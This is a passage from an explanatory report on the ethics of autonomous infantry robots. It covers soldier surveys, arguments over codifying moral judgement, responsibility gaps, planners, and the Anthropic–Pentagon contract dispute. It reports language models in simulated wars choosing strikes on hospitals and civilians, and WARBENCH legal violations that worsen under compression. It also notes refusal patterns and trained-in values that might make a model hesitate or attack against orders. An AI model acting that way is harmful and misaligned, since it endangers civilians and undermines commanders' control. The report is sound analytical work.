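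Published figures differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person. Arkin's list implies about 55%, and HuffPost also gave a little more than half. But Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, put the figure from the same survey at 44%, or 581 of 1,320.

The survey is good evidence that troops in a hard war often tolerate abuse, and respondents may well have understated their own misconduct. According to HuffPost, officials chose to survey the units that had seen the most combat. The results therefore do not represent the whole army, though they may represent the kind of unit an infantry robot would join.

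The results Arkin cites are much weaker as evidence for robots. They mostly concern troops' attitudes and whether they hit people or damaged property. None measures how often troops shot the wrong person, which is the error a robot seems most likely to make. A robot would not kick a prisoner out of anger, but it might mistake a broom for a rifle more often than a tired nineteen-year-old soldier would. Nobody has comparable figures for robots.

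Soldiers can also improve. After a second survey in 2007 gave similar results, a US general in Iraq ordered ethics training for every soldier under his command. Officers led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues surveyed one brigade before and after the training. The share of soldiers who admitted to needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers may have repeated the answers they had recently heard. Still, if such brief training produced even half of that change, the untrained soldiers of 2006 are a low standard for judging a robot.

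*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that a robot need only outperform the average soldier. That standard doesn't account for how often armies fight. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that fewer war crimes would count in favour of autonomous weapons, but lists their making wars more likely among the main objections. If robots halved the war crimes in each battle but doubled the number of battles, the total number of war crimes would stay the same.

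### Three judgements that resist rules

To outperform the soldier, the robot would need workable rules for judgements that are very hard to put into words, such as recognising surrender. A programmer might begin with "do not fire at anyone whose hands are raised". But a fighter might step out of a doorway with his hands up and a rifle slung across his chest. If the programmer has added "unless a weapon is within reach", the robot may shoot him, and he cannot get rid of the rifle without touching it. Without that exception, any fighter could raise his hands, walk up to the robot's squad and open fire.

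Each added clause about slings, distance or walking speed would fix one case and miss another. Soldiers are trying to judge whether the man intends to surrender, and raised hands are only evidence of that. Arkin's point about self-preservation helps when the robot is alone, because a fake surrender would then endanger only the robot. When a squad is behind it, a fake surrender could also kill soldiers, so the robot cannot take the same risk.

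Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on what that person thinks is happening. Pfaff, in *Ethics in Complex Contingencies*, describes US soldiers who knocked at an apartment where they had heard that Saddam Hussein loyalists were hiding. They shouted in English and Arabic that they were the US Army. A few minutes later they heard a shot from inside and could not tell whether it was aimed at them. They broke down the door, threw in a percussion grenade, and found that they had killed a teenage girl and her father, who had fired because he took the soldiers for criminals.

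"Anyone who shoots at soldiers is taking part" is about as clear as a rule on this subject can be, and it arguably gives the wrong answer about the father, who thought he was defending his home. A rule that also required a hostile purpose would do better, but no sensor in the corridor could have detected his purpose. The soldiers had human judgement and also got it wrong, with little time and their own lives at risk. A robot at that door could have waited for a second shot or for somebody to speak, so the case supports Arkin even though it counts against simple rules.

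Proportionality is hard for another reason, which is that civilian harm and military advantage share no unit. Suppose a programmer values an enemy headquarters at 40 points, and the robot expects an attack on it to kill six civilians. It might then attack only if

**6w ≤ 40**

where w is the number of points that one civilian life costs. If w is 5, the harm comes to 30 points and the robot attacks. If w is 10, it comes to 60 and the robot holds fire. The law supplies no value for w.

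Human commanders have no such number either. They compare one particular headquarters with the people around it, and a court can later ask for their reasons. Whoever sets w makes that judgement once, in advance, for every headquarters the robot will find. People could at least inspect the number, unlike a commander's instincts.

A decent soldier would also decline some shots that the law permits. An enemy soldier washing in a river is a lawful target, but some soldiers would let him finish and go. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that a targeting system may correctly identify a combatant and still miss a reason to spare him, because nobody could train it on every factor that might matter.

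### Whether anyone can codify moral judgement

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned this kind of difficulty into a general argument. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets it out in steps, which come to this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
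2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The argument is meant to apply to all future machines as well as present ones. Prominent philosophers support its second premise. John McDowell wrote that anyone who mechanically followed a code, however subtle, would eventually reach an answer that seemed plainly mistaken. Jonathan Dancy denies that moral judgement works from general principles. Other philosophers accept principles but argue that applying them already requires judgement, so a list of principles could not produce it. The problem with raised hands and slings is consistent with all these views.

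The first premise is easier to attack. Machines recognise faces because engineers trained them on examples, even though nobody has written down a full set of rules for the task. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that a learning system could likewise infer its own moral principles from a large set of cases, without a programmer listing them. That was speculative in 2015, but language models now answer moral questions in ordinary words, though this does not show how good their judgement would be in a firefight.

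Wood and Rebera disagree. They hold that human sensitivity to a situation can't be codified, and that if it could, engineers would probably have coded it into machines already. This doesn't rule out a machine that learns the skill without anyone coding it. Their objection that large learned systems are opaque is stronger. Neither users nor developers can trace how an input to such a system led to an output, so they may not know which mistakes to expect or where the system is unsafe to use.

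Arkin and colleagues kept learned networks out of the ethical parts of their design for a related reason, which is that people can check and correct explicit rules. Learning may therefore avoid the first premise, but it loses the governor's best feature, rules that a lawyer could read.

Another reply is that soldiers have to follow rules too, because armies do not leave the laws of war to each soldier's conscience. A soldier may be more merciful than the rules require but not less, so a robot that follows them and holds fire when in doubt would lack only the extra mercy. Human judgement also sometimes fails to give an answer, as it did for the 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines who had not known how to respond. This reply works well for a flat prohibition, such as the ban on shooting prisoners, but badly for proportionality, where the rule itself requires judgement.

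The most practical reply is that robots might get better results than soldiers even without moral judgement. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish moral mistakes from empirical ones, such as misidentifying a target, and practical ones, such as firing too late. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Philosophical Disquisitions gives a hypothetical example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a robot with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 150 more mistakes than the robot.

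It is hard to prefer the soldier on those numbers, and the three philosophers accept that a large enough improvement could outweigh their objection. But the numbers are invented, and the designers of an infantry robot need the most evidence for their claims about its empirical mistakes on a street.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a separate objection that would apply even to a robot with perfect aim and target selection. They argue that, in the just-war tradition, people who kill should do so for the right reasons. A machine can't act for reasons, because that requires beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but cannot appreciate why killing matters. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, however well they behaved.

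Two of the three, Purves and Jenkins, later conceded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot kill for the right reasons cannot kill for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern about motives would favour robots. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that the original objection is unsound.

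Landmines make the objection look even weaker. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be better in that respect, even though it would have no reasons for selecting its victims. Their objection still counts for something on this view, but a villager crossing the field would surely prefer the mine that can recognise civilians.

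### What the logical-limits theorem proves

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, look for a limit that can be proved mathematically. They begin with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one group of people unless someone diverts it towards another. Neither humans nor machines can solve their early versions, because every option is bad or a vital fact is missing. They then construct a case that has a right answer and in which all the facts are available.

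An engineer who may be a villain delivers software to control a railway switch while workers are repairing one of the tracks. A robot must detain her while it checks whether any input could make the software send a trolley onto that track. It must keep her in custody if so and release her if not. The robot can read all the code and has unlimited time.

No program can get this right for every piece of software the engineer might bring. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write another program, D, that reads any program's code and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever".

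When D is given its own code, it stops only if H output "runs forever", and it runs forever only if H output "stops". H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The railway switch raises the same problem. For any program B and input y, the engineer could write switch software that reads a string of n symbols, runs B on y for n steps, and diverts the trolley only if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes, in time roughly proportional to n. Some string will make it divert the trolley if and only if B eventually stops on y. A robot that could always judge the switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

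In the military version, drones land on suspicious self-driving vehicles, read the autopilot's code, and use deadly force against the convoy if the code is malicious. The theorem shows that no drone could be right about every possible autopilot, but a drone might still be right about every autopilot it is likely to meet. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the failures might be rare and artificial. The theorem is also about reading code, and nobody has shown that recognising a surrendering man is a problem of this kind.

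Their own recommendations include a partial solution, which is to require manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. Checking a finished proof is far easier than deciding from scratch whether any program is safe. However, some harmless software would fail the check because nobody had supplied a proof, and in the railway story an innocent engineer would stay locked up.

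Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard could do better than the robot. If human thinking is a form of computation, the theorem applies equally to people. If it is not, people might escape the theorem in principle, but nobody is known to be able to settle every halting question. In practice, a soldier trying to check a million lines of code would fail long before the theorem mattered. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer soldiers to robots, although Englert and colleagues cite it in support of a ban. They are more persuasive when they warn that a government could misuse it to excuse a robot's crime as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception".

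### Who answers for a wrongful killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks there may be nobody to put on trial for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It attacks perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, not because it has malfunctioned or misread the scene.

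Programmers who build a robot to learn cannot predict what it will do. If it commits a crime, its commander did not order the crime and could not control the robot's choice. Punishing the robot would be pointless unless it could suffer. Yet Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and that without this we treat our enemies "like vermin". On this view, armies should not use such weapons at all.

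Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply by comparing robots to child soldiers, as Sparrow had also done. A child with a rifle may not be fully responsible for the people he shoots. But the adults who armed him and led him into battle certainly are, because it is at least negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it. A commander who sent out an incompetent robot would be responsible for the same reason.

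Negligence is a less convincing charge if the robot passed every reasonable test and then failed once. For such cases, Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a product must meet. If a well-built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame. A company that knowingly sells a malaria drug with a small risk of hallucinations is responsible for those hallucinations but may not deserve blame.

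Public authorities would have to set a tolerance level for robots, and Simpson and Müller think the decisive question is whether the robots spread risk fairly. A robot that saved soldiers' lives by killing more bystanders would presumably spread it unfairly.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) blames the commander, who chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. But foreseeing possible errors doesn't seem to be enough for blame. Every driver can foresee that cars sometimes kill people, but we blame a driver only for taking an unreasonable risk. To decide whether the commander took such a risk, a court would need to know how the robot had performed in tests and what the commander knew about those tests.

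Even a blameworthy commander may not have committed a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) warns of acts that would be crimes if someone had intended them, but for which nobody could be held legally responsible. A commander who carelessly sends an unreliable robot into a village might not intend to kill civilians, and the robot has no intentions that a court could judge.

In Arkin and colleagues' advisory program, the operator ticks a box to accept each order that could require the robot to fire. This makes clear who authorised the mission but gives that person no more control over what the robot does. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, restate the underlying worry, which is that a "moral buffer" weakens people's responsibility.

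*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a division of the responsibility gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the Zaporizhzhia case, even if someone were culpable for launching the drone and could be punished, there would still be a gap in moral accountability if nobody could explain to the families why it flew into a building. There would also be a gap in public accountability if no public body had to answer for the deaths, and a gap in active responsibility if nobody had been given the job of preventing them.

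The same paper reports John Danaher's view that a responsibility gap can sometimes be desirable, because it relieves people of tragic choices. Sparrow would answer that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a robot capable of moral distinctions could also learn to respond to blame. Blaming it might well improve its behaviour. But on Sparrow's argument, as Simpson and Müller summarise it, a robot that could really suffer punishment would probably have a life of moral value, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

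### Whether death by machine is an indignity

Even if someone answers for every death, many people would still feel that it is worse to die because a machine selected them. Sparrow returned to this in *Robots and respect* (2016), drawing on Thomas Nagel's work on the morality of war. As Skerker and colleagues explain the argument, even an enemy is owed a relationship with a person who recognises him as a human being and judges that he is a legitimate target. When a robot selects him, Sparrow says, in some sense nobody decides that he should die.

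Skerker and colleagues find this version unconvincing. A robot that is just a machine cannot break the relationship between the target and the person who launched it, and a robot that is a full moral agent can recognise the target's humanity itself. Long-range weapons raise a similar problem, since a howitzer crew may never see the people they kill. Sparrow has compared autonomous weapons to weapons that are evil in themselves. But poison gas and napalm belong in that group because they cause needless suffering, and a bullet from a robot need not hurt more than one from a soldier.

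Another explanation of the unease is that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked as part of a mutual arrangement with other soldiers, who understand what a human life is worth. On this account, a machine cannot understand this because it has no plans of its own and no sense of its own mortality. A commander therefore cannot hand over the permission to kill to a machine, and breaks the arrangement by trying.

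This explains why the objection would remain however much cameras or software improved. But it depends on a disputed theory of war and fits volunteers better than conscripts, who never agreed to anything. Skerker and colleagues set conscripts aside and say they aim to state a common intuition precisely, not to persuade sceptics.

The argument also covers only combatants. Civilians have not given anyone the right to kill them, and they have good reason to prefer the attacker who makes the fewest mistakes. A robot could therefore wrong the soldiers it kills and still be the safest weapon for nearby civilians. Skerker and colleagues do not say whether the wrong to soldiers or the safety of civilians should matter more.

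### Putting human judgement before the launch

Wood and Rebera suggest compensating for a machine's lack of moral judgement by relying on the judgement of the people who decide when and where to send it. They doubt that a human supervisor is enough, because the supervisor may be too slow, fail to understand the system, or trust it too much. They also treat judgement as a finite resource. An officer who has to approve a hundred targets a day is unlikely to give the last one as much thought as the first.

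They would instead train officers in practical wisdom and teach them enough about each system to use it responsibly. An officer could learn that a robot performs badly in crowds, and so send it into an abandoned quarry but not a market, without understanding its neural network.

This is sensible advice for known faults, but an opaque system may have others that nobody has found. If the radio link fails, the officer's judgement also becomes more out of date with every minute after the launch. The quarry may be empty when the robot sets off at noon, but by two o'clock a family may be sheltering there from the shelling.

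## Tactical judgement from planners and language models

An officer's judgement goes out of date after an autonomous robot is launched, so the robot needs some judgement of its own. Armies also expect infantry soldiers to use their own judgement. A US Army order includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, so that soldiers can still act sensibly once the plan fails.

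Suppose a squad has orders to take a house beside a bridge so that engineers can cross. They arrive to find that the enemy has blown up the bridge. The soldiers could still take the house, and some of them might die doing it, but doing so would no longer help the engineers cross. A good squad leader would report the change and ask for new orders, or look for another crossing.

Soldiers also have to choose cover and timing. A brick wall stops bullets, while a hedge only hides the person behind it. A soldier crossing a street may do better to wait until the smoke has thickened or the enemy gunner has to reload.

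These choices, often made before anyone fires, affect who gets hurt. A machine gun beside a school draws return fire towards the school. Additional Protocol I requires forces to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. But the published rules of Arkin's ethical governor concern attacks, so a robot could take up that position without breaking them, and only the planner could keep it away.

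### Search, reward and language

The oldest way to build a planner is to have it search a map. It divides the ground into cells, gives each a cost, and looks for the route with the lowest total. A common algorithm called A* always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

**f = g + h**

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h is never too high, the route it finds is the cheapest on the map.

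Suppose the robot has to reach a street corner. Each metre of a route adds 1 penalty point, and each metre in view of an enemy window adds 3 more.

| Route | Length | Part in enemy view | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 100 m | 60 m | 280 |
| Alley | 180 m | 10 m | 210 |
| Courtyard | 120 m | None | 120 |

The planner picks the courtyard. If families are sheltering there, the robot may draw fire onto them, so a designer might add a penalty to that route. With a penalty of 50 points, the courtyard's total is 170, which is still the lowest. With a penalty of 100, its total is 220, and the robot takes the alley. But if a second gunner appears and doubles the exposed part of the alley, the alley's total rises to 240 and the robot goes back to the courtyard. A prohibition is firmer because the designer removes the courtyard from the map, so the planner can't choose it however dangerous the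 other routes are for the robot. Either method works only if the map shows that the families are there.

Search also takes its destination as given. If the enemy blows up the bridge that made the house worth reaching, the planner will still find good routes to the house.

Reinforcement learning produces a planner by trial and error, usually in simulation. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the expected total:

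**E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]**

Each r is a reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program may discover tactics that nobody wrote down, such as waiting for smoke. It may also learn things that are true only in the simulator. If simulated civilians always run from gunfire, it could learn to treat anyone who stays still as a fighter, but a frightened civilian on a real street may well stay still.

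A designer can subtract points for harming civilians, as with the courtyard penalty, but the program can still choose a harmful action if it earns enough points elsewhere. The designer can also cap the expected harm, but this limits only the average. A limit of 0.01 civilian deaths per mission allows one death in every hundred missions, or ten deaths in one mission out of a thousand. To rule out an action altogether, the designer needs a filter that removes it before the program chooses, and the filter, like the governor, depends on correct labels. There is also a danger that the designer will choose a reward that measures the wrong thing.

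Developers train language models to predict text, and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly. A vision-language model also accepts images, and some versions turn an instruction and a camera picture directly into robot movements. These models appeal to armies because the input can include the purpose of an order, such as "so that engineers can cross". A language model could therefore infer that the house no longer matters, which a route planner cannot do.

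However, this training does not directly optimise for winning the fight or obeying the law. Both influence the model only as far as the examples and ratings reflected them. Designers can add moral constraints through further training, written instructions given with each task, or a separate check on the output. They can also score the plans on results, but *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a planner scored only on enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the errors of attrition warfare.

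A real robot would probably combine these methods. A language model might read the order and pick a destination, a search algorithm might find the route, and a learned controller might move the legs or wheels. The language model would have the most influence over the robot's goals, so testing its choices matters most.

### Ninety simulated wars

Armies are already trying out language models as planners, though for headquarters, not robots. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to build Thunderforge, a system for drafting operation plans and testing them in simulated wargames. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets such models choose.

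Each of the 90 simulations put one model in charge of six fictional nations in an air war. Over 14 turns, each nation could choose three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and air strikes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. Drinkall used four measures:

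- **Civilian Target Rate:** the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals.
- **Dual-use Target Rate:** the same average for targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations.
- **Mean Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value:** the average civilian casualties expected from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target.
- **Max Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value:** the expected casualties of the most harmful strike in each simulation, averaged over all simulations.

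The casualty values are rough. Drinkall averaged the casualties from three historical attacks on each kind of target, which gave 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. These values are useful for comparing models but do not predict deaths.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
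| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The percentages in the first column look worse than the models' individual choices. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns makes 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. But small rates add up. If a planner makes an unlawful choice with probability p each time, independently, the chance of at least one in n decisions is

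**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If p is 1% and n is 84, the total number of turns the six nations take, the chance of at least one occurrence is 57%. An infantry robot might make 84 decisions in an afternoon.

Expected harm also rose as the wars went on. The average casualty value per strike was 16.5 in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a short test would underestimate the harm a robot would do late in a long mission.

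The list of actions correctly identified the hospital and the refugee camp, so bad sensor data cannot explain why the models sometimes chose to strike them. However, half the available actions were attacks, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The study also has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether officers playing the same game would have done better.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of what a model of late 2026 would do.

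### WARBENCH

WARBENCH, published by Li and colleagues in March 2026, is a newer and more tactical test. It has 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. For very large wars, the team used one local engagement. Many scenarios contain a legal problem, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Each model recommends a course of action, which is scored from 0 to 1 for decision quality. This score covers targets, resources, timing and protection of the model's own forces. A separate compliance score gives the share of legal tests that the model passed.

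| Model | Type | Compliance | Decision quality in urban scenarios | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 92.0% | 0.80 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 88.5% | 0.74 | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 85.0% | 0.71 | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large, open | 82.2% | 0.64 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large, open | 79.0% | 0.63 | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Large, open | 75.6% | 0.59 | 5.1% |
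| Qwen3.5-4B | Small | 38.5% | 0.13 | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Small | 35.0% | 0.16 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Small | 31.0% | 0.11 | 1.5% |

Even the best model failed about one legal test in twelve. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. Every model did worse in towns than in open or desert terrain, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94.

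The small models matter most for an infantry robot, because a robot that loses its radio link has to rely on its own computer. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, which is much more powerful than the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone. The models took about half a minute per decision, against a target of five seconds. Engineers can speed up a model by quantization, which stores its internal numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cut Llama 3.2 3B's decision time from 26.8 seconds to 17.1, which is still far too slow. Its decision quality fell by about two-fifths, from 0.17 to 0.10, while its compliance fell by three-quarters, from 31.0% to 7.5%. The other two small models also lost proportionally more compliance than tactical skill, so testing only whether a compressed model can still plan would miss most of the damage.

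Li and colleagues then removed or falsified parts of the scenarios:

| Information given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% replaced with contradictory reports | 0.48 |

Conflicting information impaired the models' judgement more than missing information did. Given conflicting reports, the models tended to pick one and ignore the other instead of becoming more cautious. When too much information was missing, they often relied on whatever number remained, such as each side's troop count. They rarely asked for clarification, whereas a soldier in that position can send someone to look.

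Some of the models can reason in writing before they answer. Turning this on improved compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points across five models but barely changed decision quality. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the models' writing out legal considerations, such as whether a building is protected, before choosing, and suggest telling a model to list the relevant legal constraints first. A headquarters could easily take this precaution, but a robot that already takes half a minute to decide would slow further.

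They also conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a legal constraint, because the models that noticed more constraints also broke fewer. This is plausible, but the larger models were better at nearly everything, so the correlation does not prove it.

The scoring also has a weakness, because all three judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were among the models being scored. They used checklists written by military law experts. In a sample of 27 scenarios, pairs of judges agreed 87% of the time, and their scores correlated strongly with those of human experts. This makes the broad ranking believable, but not a three-point gap between two leading models. The main results include no scores for human officers. Companies have since released stronger models than any of the nine, but a more capable large model helps a robot only if it can run on board or the communications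 link holds.

### Rules written for a robot in an office

Developers of robot models use a written list of principles, called a constitution, to make the models notice hazards. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced for chatbots in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and developers then train it on the rewritten answers. A simpler version puts the principles in the model's instructions without changing its training.

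Google DeepMind used the simpler version in AutoRT, a system that let a fleet of office robots propose their own tasks. A vision-language model described what the robot could see, a language model suggested tasks, and a "robot constitution" helped it reject unsafe ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), the first rule was that a robot may not injure a human being. Other rules barred tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints grew too large, and a human supervisor with a physical off switch kept them in sight.

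Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, then built a test for this kind of judgement at Google DeepMind. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects are, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove, rather than just avoiding collisions. Their ASIMOV benchmark, which is separate from a US military ethics programme with the same name, draws on real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. They also had models write constitutions from such material and amend the rules to add nuance. With the best generated constitution, a model's answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no constitution.

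Some of this would carry over to a battlefield. A robot that recognises a gas cylinder near a flame, or knows not to block the only exit from a crowded room, would be safer anywhere. The hospital reports would also help a robot that carried wounded soldiers.

The rule against injuring people would not carry over to an infantry robot. An office robot can obey it without knowing who anyone is, but an armed robot needs a rule such as "do not injure a human being unless that person is a lawful target", which brings back all the problems of identifying fighters, surrender and proportionality. AutoRT could also reject any task that involved a person, but an infantry robot that did the same would have hardly any tasks left.

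Another problem is that people agree less about military conduct. Human answers are a reasonable standard for household safety because nearly everyone can see why a toy should not go on a stove. But in the 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half the soldiers agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. A military constitution trained to match the answers of soldiers like these could reproduce their attitudes. Matching the answers of military lawyers might be better, but lawyers also disagree about proportionality.

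An army would presumably want to remove a commercial model's general reluctance to discuss violence. In WARBENCH, that reluctance did not reliably predict lawful conduct. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often when it answered. The three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, yet no model refused any from post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was similar. Removing refusals might therefore reduce lawfulness only slightly, but the altered model would need to be tested, given how much compression reduced the small models' compliance.

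### Whose constraints the machine follows

A model's developer or supplier can put limits on it that the army did not ask for. Such limits were the subject of a legal dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Pentagon in 2026.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

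Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's limits on Claude's use came from knowing how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, a reason that would still apply if the technology improved.

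The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, likewise argued that those most accountable to the American people, not companies seeking profit, should set the terms of war. An official memo added the security argument that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

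Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo, later described a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander under fire would have little time for such a call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond these usage limits, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

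Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formalized the designation under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. On security, the government did not answer the evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

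On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, two to one, under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority called the model "unpredictable" and a "fundamental black box", while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

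Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable to kill people without supervision, and the judges thought this unpredictability was a reason to let the Pentagon exclude it. The WARBENCH results give some support to both views. Neither court decided whether an army may put a language model in an autonomous weapon.

The disputed terms were promises in a contract and would not have stopped a robot from firing. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Values instilled by training, however, stay in the model after delivery. A commander might find that a model hesitates to attack for reasons no officer approved, or that it attacks too readily. The Pentagon's existing pre-deployment testing would catch some of these problems.

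Terms that allow "all lawful uses" leave the law and the army's own orders as the only limits. Officials answer to voters and courts in a way that a company does not, and a company can change its terms whenever it likes. These are good reasons not to let a supplier approve individual attacks, but much weaker reasons to object when a supplier declines to sell its product for a job it believes the product will do badly.

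The Pentagon's technology chief confirmed in September that 90% of its classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The Pentagon has also begun deploying leading models adapted for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

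Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Even a complete victory would not put Anthropic's limits into a military robot, because the California ruling also recognises that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, including one that sets no limits.

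## How a robot identifies a target, and what happens when its sensors disagree

Any planning model depends on information from the robot's sensors and recognition software about the people in front of it. An infantry robot would probably carry several kinds of sensor, because each kind fails in different conditions.

### From sensor readings to a label

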